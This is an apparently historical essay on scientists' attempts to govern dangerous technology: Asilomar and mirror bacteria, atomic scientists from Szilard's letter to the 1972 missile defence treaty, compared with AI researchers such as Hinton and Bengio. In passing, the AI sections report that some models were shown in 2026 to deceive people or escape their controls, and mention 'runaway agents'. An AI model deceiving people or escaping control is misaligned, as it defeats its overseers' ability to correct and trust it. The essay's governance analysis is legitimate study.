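In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the conference. Their agenda included biological weapons and the use of AI in biology. Groups of participants wrote separate appeals, which they called "entreaties", rather than trying to agree on one set of rules. The meeting addressed part of the critics' complaint about narrowness, but separate appeals are harder for a funding agency to adopt quickly than a single set of rules.

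The participants also discussed mirror bacteria, which have prompted a warning much like Berg's. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each. Their proteins, for example, are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that immune systems might fail to recognise one, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then spread among people, animals and plants.

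Some of the 38, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells and, like Berg, gave up their own research. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. They acted at a much earlier stage than Berg did, since they thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away. They therefore had less to give up, because no laboratory was close to success and no company depended on the work. A direct test of the danger would require making the organism, so they may never get the reassurance that biologists got about *E. coli* by 1979.

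### How AI differs

Grace compared the two cases in 2015 and noted that leading biologists had raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led efforts on AI risk. Hinton and Bengio have since removed much of that difference, but other differences make Asilomar a poor guide to what AI scientists can achieve by themselves.

The biologists who called for the moratorium controlled much of the work. Cohen and Boyer could stop their own experiments, and most of the other leading researchers could meet in one chapel. Most signatories of the AI pause letter were not training advanced models themselves, so they needed a handful of rival companies to agree to stop. Biologists also competed fiercely, but a biologist who waited seven months risked losing credit for a discovery, while an AI company that paused might lose customers and investors.

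The NIH funded the vast majority of the research, so it could enforce the biologists' rules by making compliance a condition of its grants, without waiting for Congress. Private companies were free to ignore the guidelines, but Grace found that they followed them more rigorously than most universities did, since they had more money for safety and good reasons to comply. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, so no government agency can stop a training run by withholding a grant. Officials need a law or the companies' consent, which is why so many of the promises since 2023 have been voluntary.

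Biologists could also test the hazard soon after they identified it, because they already had the bacteria and could measure how long a strain survived and whether it colonised an animal's gut. Grace found no sign that anybody at Asilomar was preparing for a danger 15 or more years away. AI developers can test whether today's models deceive people or escape their controls, and the incidents of 2026 showed that some do, but they can't test more capable systems that nobody has built. Berg became less worried after four years of experiments with the organisms he had feared, while Bengio's renewed optimism in 2026 rests mainly on a mathematical argument about a design he hopes to build.

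## Physicists and nuclear weapons policy, 1939 to 1972

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had less control over their work than the biologists who met at Asilomar, who could stop much of the research that worried them. The US government owned the laboratories, the uranium and the bombs, so the physicists could only try to persuade it. They tried repeatedly, and the results varied widely.

| Date | What scientists asked for | What governments did |
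|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | Support for research on nuclear chain reactions | Set up a committee and granted $6,000 |
| June and July 1945 | No surprise atomic attack on Japan | Bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| From October 1945 | Civilian control of atomic energy at home | Passed the Atomic Energy Act within ten months |
| 1945 to 1946 | International control of atomic energy | Negotiated and failed to agree |
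| October 1949 | No all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb | Went ahead with the bomb |
| 1955 to 1963 | An end to nuclear tests | Banned all tests except those underground |
| 1964 to 1972 | Limits on missile defence | Signed a treaty that lasted 30 years |

### Szilard's letter and his petition

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. German chemists split uranium at the end of 1938, and Szilard feared that Hitler's government would build a bomb. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, and asked Albert Einstein to sign it because the president was more likely to read a letter from Einstein.

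The Manhattan Project, the programme that built the atomic bomb, began three years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which people often credit with starting it. By then, British physicists had calculated that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. Einstein's fame got Roosevelt's attention, but the British calculation probably did more to secure funding for the project.

By 1945 Szilard was trying to prevent the use of the bomb he had asked for. He had wanted it because Germany might get one, and Germany surrendered in May. His view of the physics had not changed. Hinton, by contrast, revised his view of what the technology itself could do.

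The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project, to try to prevent an arms race after the war. Churchill's reaction was that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021).

In June 1945 James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the project's Chicago laboratory, led a committee of seven that included Szilard. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the American monopoly would be short, because foreign scientists knew the basic physics and a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium. The committee thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report.

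The committee then argued that a surprise attack on Japan would be a mistake whether or not countries could agree on international control. If they could, an attack would destroy the trust they needed, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island. If they couldn't, an arms race would start as soon as others knew that the bomb worked, so the United States should delay even a demonstration while it increased its lead. The argument is clever because it doesn't depend on optimism about international control, or even on an objection to bombing cities. But Franck and his colleagues wrote little about the soldiers who might die if the war went on, which was what most officials cared about in the summer of 1945.

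Szilard made a more openly moral appeal on 17 July, the day after the first test explosion. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Truman had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

### Why both appeals failed

The Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on atomic policy, had concluded on 1 June that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck's committee finished its report ten days later. Army censors changed "million" to "thousand" where the scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb.

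Other scientists advised the opposite. According to a Stanford University timeline, Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago project, took copies of the report to Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. The four men, who made up the government's scientific panel, replied on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials who wanted scientific support for using the bomb therefore had the support of scientists at least as eminent as Franck and Szilard.

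Szilard's petition had to pass through the army, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held it until 1 August. Neither Truman nor his secretary of war had seen it when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later. The petition might not have changed Truman's mind anyway. The Allies had published surrender terms at Potsdam on 26 July and Japan had not accepted them, so Truman could have said that he had more or less met Szilard's condition. But Szilard had asked for detailed terms, and the published ones did not mention the atomic bomb or the emperor's future.

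Officials later made lists of the people who signed the petition, sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important", and noted when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, concludes that officials used the lists to punish the signers.

In *The ferment at the met lab*, Smith (1976) attributes the failure partly to how little influence scientists have over political and military leaders during total war. That seems right, and later events support it. By the following autumn, the war was over and the bomb was no longer secret, so many of the same people could talk to Congress and the newspapers.

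### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which War Department advisers had helped to write. It would have created an atomic energy commission that military officers could run in some circumstances. Scientists who shared information without permission could have faced five years in prison. The House committee scheduled one day of hearings.

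Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos hurried to Washington. They formed a federation with a small office and one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and gained the support of groups such as the League of Women Voters and a large trade union federation. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that their protests were flooding the House committee, which agreed to a second day of hearings.

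Truman then withdrew his support for the bill. A Senate committee spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics with the help of the physicist Edward Condon, and its chairman, Brien McMahon, introduced a replacement. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. Under the new law, five civilians would run the Atomic Energy Commission and control the production and storage of bombs.

The best-known scientists had mostly been on the losing side. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer considered the May-Johnson bill acceptable, Oppenheimer with some misgivings. Two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, testified for it. The younger scientists won because they organised quickly, had the support of large organisations, and knew things Congress urgently wanted to learn. They also objected to specific clauses of the bill,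 much as Anthropic did when it got SB 1047 amended.

The scientists had campaigned against both military control and secrecy, and they won less than they had hoped. Senators added a military liaison committee, and the president could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. The scientists largely lost on secrecy. The act made almost all information about atomic weapons secret by default, ended most cooperation with Britain and allowed the death penalty for some disclosures. The museum's claim that the law relaxed restrictions on sharing scientific knowledge is therefore too generous.

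The federation's influence did not last long either. *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a Physics World review of a book by the historian Jessica Wang, describes how loyalty oaths and FBI investigations spread through American science. Civilian control has lasted, though, and the Department of Energy, a civilian agency, is responsible for designing and building American warheads.

### Why international control failed

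Congress alone could give civilians control of American atomic energy, but international control required Soviet consent. According to the historian Alice Kimball Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965), the scientists' main arguments to win the public over were that nobody could keep a monopoly on the bomb or defend against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation.

In January 1946 the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, with a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal. Oppenheimer was the leading scientist among the consultants. Their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), separated "safe" activities, such as medical research, from "dangerous" ones, such as mining and enriching uranium. An international authority would own and run everything dangerous. Inspectors could then recognise cheating more easily, because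 any enrichment plant under national control would break the rules, whatever its purpose.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the new authority was working. Soviet diplomats wanted countries to destroy their bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. The talks had in effect failed by the end of the year, although they continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

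The scientists still had remarkable influence. Within a year of Hiroshima, the American government had formally proposed giving up its most powerful weapon and letting an international body own uranium mines. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, by Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), examines this episode for lessons about later technologies. According to extracts in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics are in crisis, governments may adopt proposals that would normally seem naive.

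Baruch's changes made it easier for Stalin to refuse, but a gentler plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine it. American scientists had persuaded their own government but had no comparable access to Stalin's.

### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which the physicists called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and adding fuel makes it more powerful. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its committee of scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

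The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated a better than even chance of building a hydrogen bomb within five years. The bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows roughly as $E^{2/3}$, where $E$ is the energy, because a blast spreads in three dimensions but a city covers only two. Releasing 1,000 times the energy would therefore devastate about $1000^{2/3} = 100$ times the area.

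All eight members at the meeting opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought this could work without inspectors, because each side could probably detect the other's tests from a distance.

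Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue on 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes the decision as virtually inevitable, given Truman's inclinations, his concern about congressional and public opinion, and his respect for the analysis of Acheson, by then secretary of state. Truman had also ordered officials and advisers to keep the matter secret, so the scientists who knew most could not campaign as they had in 1945. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent of Americans supported building the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it. Yet about half of those polled wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

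Galison and Bernstein show that most of the leading scientists changed sides on nuclear weapons policy, some of them several times. Historians often describe two fixed camps instead, one led by Oppenheimer and the other by Edward Teller.

| Scientist | Mid-1945 | September 1945 | 1947 to 1948 | October 1949 to January 1950 | After the 1951 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Uneasily for | Against | Accepted it |
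| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, unless the Soviets built one | Worked on it |
| Compton | For | Against | For | For | Not given |
| Teller | For | For | For | For | For |

Events outside the laboratory prompted most of these changes. The physicists turned against the Super after seeing what atomic bombs had done to two cities, and several supported it again when the Baruch Plan failed and the Cold War began. In September 1945 Compton wrote that he and his colleagues would prefer defeat in war to a victory won with such a weapon. Two or three years later he wanted the United States to have it first. Politicians could therefore find eminent physicists who supported either policy, including some who had supported both at different times, and would have been unwise to treat any one change of mind as final.

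The last change came from a technical discovery. Early hydrogen bomb designs relied on heating the fuel and needed large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Making enough for one bomb might have meant giving up 100 or more atomic bombs. In March 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed using X-rays from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel, which removed many of the obstacles. Hans Bethe, who had argued publicly against the hydrogen bomb, then joined the work, as he had always said he would if the Soviet Union might build one first.

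Oppenheimer supported the new approach too. He later explained that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue only afterwards about what to do with it. Hinton used to quote this remark when people asked how he could work on a dangerous technology, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, but he no longer does.

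### What dissent cost Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer's change of view did not satisfy his opponents. In 1952 several scientists wrote to Truman to oppose Oppenheimer's reappointment as an adviser, and one of them, the chemist Kenneth Pitzer, told the FBI that Oppenheimer might be disloyal. Air Force leaders distrusted him because he wanted to rely less on long-range nuclear bombing.

At a security hearing in 1954, a lawyer for the Atomic Energy Commission questioned Oppenheimer about the advice on the hydrogen bomb he had signed in 1949. Oppenheimer first said that his opposition had not been unqualified or permanent. TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he then admitted the text opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. The commission withdrew his security clearance.

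Besides his opinions about the hydrogen bomb, the charges against Oppenheimer included his friendships with Communists and his wartime lie to security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. But officials had known about these for years and had continued to ask for his advice. The government annulled the decision to revoke his security clearance in 2022, long after his death.

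Hinton gave up a job so that he could speak freely, whereas Oppenheimer lost access to the information he needed to advise the government. Other government scientists could see from his punishment that they too might be punished for dissent, even for advice given privately at officials' request.

It is still debatable whether the 1949 advice was right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975), the physicist Herbert York called the committee's opposition "basically correct" and argued that the United States could have waited and still caught up if the Soviet Union had gone ahead. But six of the committee's members had thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have such a bomb within a decade, and it tested one in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign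 of weakness. So even if York was right that the United States could have waited safely, waiting might not have stopped the arms race, which the committee had hoped it would do.

### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with more than twice the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on people in the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Until then, opponents of the hydrogen bomb had mostly warned about a future war, but now tests were harming people in peacetime.

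The philosopher Bertrand Russell issued the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in July 1955. Ten other prominent intellectuals, most of them scientists, had signed it, including Einstein shortly before he died. They asked governments to find peaceful ways to settle all their disputes, which was too broad a request for any government to carry out. Their call for a scientific conference was more productive. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for one in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and it became a regular series at which Soviet and Western scientists could talk privately. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more like these meetings than like the extinction statement.

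Linus Pauling, an American chemist, made a narrower demand. In January 1958 he gave the UN a petition from more than 9,000 scientists for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. A Senate subcommittee later ordered him to name those who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused.

Pauling and Teller disagreed publicly about how dangerous fallout was, partly because they described the risk in different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fallout gives each of 3 billion people an added lifetime risk of fatal illness of one in 100,000. Teller could call this negligible for any individual, and Pauling could reply that it would be expected to kill 30,000 people. Researchers in St Louis made the danger easier to grasp when they collected baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests.

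Scientists also had to show that governments could verify a test ban. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 land stations could detect most explosions above 5 kilotons. Later research suggested that underground tests would be harder to identify, and Teller and others argued that the Soviet Union could hide them. Scientists at a Pugwash meeting in 1962 proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors as a partial solution. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea and offered two or three on-site inspections a year, but President Kennedy wanted at least seven.

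The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests. On 5 August 1963 they signed a treaty that prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations without entering the other's territory.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 best explains the timing of the test ban treaty. Negotiators had understood most of the technical problems since 1958, but they reached agreement only after the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war. Concern about fallout explains much of the public demand for a treaty. The superpowers' own interests help explain its limits, since both countries could continue to improve their weapons through underground tests while making it harder for others to catch up.

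Scientists measured the fallout from nuclear tests and worked out which tests governments could monitor. They had tried for years to get a test ban treaty and would probably not have succeeded without the Cuban missile crisis. But Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had much less to agree on in 1963 if scientists had not already done this work.

### The missile defence treaty of 1972

Scientists may have had more influence on the next treaty, because their argument was less obvious. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued that a defence against nuclear missiles could speed up the arms race, although most people assume that it makes a country safer.

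Suppose a country believes that $R$ of its warheads must reach their targets to deter an attack, and its rival can shoot down a fraction $d$ of them. It then needs to launch

$$N = \frac{R}{1-d}$$

With $R = 100$ and no defence, the country needs 100 warheads. It needs 200 if the rival can stop half of them, and 500 if the rival can stop 80 per cent. The country will probably build for the worst case, even if the defence would work badly in a war. Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin explained in 1968 that decoys could also defeat a defence far more cheaply than the defender could improve it.

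Soviet officials at first rejected limits on missile defenses. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defensive weapons saved lives and did not cause the arms race. Five years later his government signed a treaty limiting each side to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits part of this change to Soviet scientists who had heard the argument from foreign colleagues and passed it on to their leaders. He argues that outsiders struggled to reach the few people who made Soviet policy, but that an idea could spread quickly once it reached them. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* also names testing and missile defence as the two cases where scientists mattered most.

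Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They feared that the Americans would build a better missile defence system, and such systems were expensive and worked poorly. Scientists had raised the same problems with an American system, which the Senate approved in 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. Evangelista's account is still plausible because it explains why Soviet leaders came to believe that limiting defences served their interests. Costs and technical problems alone could have led them to stop building without signing a treaty.

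The 1972 treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The test ban is still in force.

### Where the scientists misjudged or narrowed the debate

The physicists on Franck's committee understood other countries' laboratories better than they understood American public opinion. The committee expected Americans to reject atomic bombing once they understood it, as they had rejected poison gas, but in a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent approved of the attacks on Japan.

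Some of their remedies were also unrealistic. Franck and his colleagues wrote that, without international control, the only effective protection would be dispersing the population of the major cities. In 1950 Szilard proposed moving millions of people, and Lilienthal, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, accused him of a "cult of doom". Others hoped for a world government. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project scientists believed the way we get out alive is world government* blames the Cold War for pushing such ideas aside, but few governments would have given up so much power at any time.

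Opponents of the Super also focused on one weapon. In the 1949 report that opposed it, Oppenheimer's committee recommended producing more atomic explosives and more atomic weapons for battlefield use. Einstein argued during the debate that the real problem was the Cold War, and that banning one type of weapon would not be nearly enough.

The test ban had a similar weakness. It removed the harm that people could see and measure, and public interest in disarmament declined afterwards. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, roughly twice as many as in 1963. This is a kind of distortion, because policy dealt with fallout much more effectively than with the danger of nuclear war. But the treaty protected people from fallout, and the scientists who wanted a complete ban did not choose to exempt underground tests.

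### How AI compares

Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, a 2024 podcast interview, places Bengio in the tradition of the physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb. Like them, he helped create the technology at issue, but he deals with different institutions.

The US government controlled the bomb from the start. Truman could have stopped the American hydrogen bomb with an order, so scientists needed to convince only a few people, although secrecy made it hard to reach them. Bengio and Hinton, by contrast, have to persuade several private companies or enough legislators to pass a law.

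Franck's committee suggested tracking every pound of uranium that countries mined. Hinton told The New York Times that AI work is harder to trace than nuclear weapons, because companies and countries can do it in secret. The closest equivalent to uranium is probably the many specialised chips needed to train the most powerful models. Inspectors could count chips, but a finished model would be harder to track because it is a file that people can copy.

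Nuclear weapons had also destroyed two cities before governments discussed international control. The extracts published by BlueDot Impact warn that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments need to act. The runaway agents of 2026 gave people a concrete example to cite but killed nobody. In this respect they are more like the first reports of fallout than like Hiroshima.

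Bengio told Obsolete that he wanted an international agency partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though he thought no existing model was quite right. Governments created the IAEA in 1957, with much weaker powers than Baruch had proposed. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The treaties of 1963 and 1972 support this view, since both covered only what each side could check from outside the other's territory.

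Bengio also said that treaties are "very slow", and the nuclear record supports his point. The test ban came 18 years after the Franck Report, and the missile defence treaty came 27 years after it. The same intervals from the 2023 extinction statement would end in 2041 and 2050. In 2023, Bengio estimated that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043.

Governments can act faster within their own borders than through international agreements. The atomic scientists needed only ten months to get the May-Johnson bill replaced with a law they preferred. But that law bound only the United States, and Soviet physicists tested their first bomb three years later.
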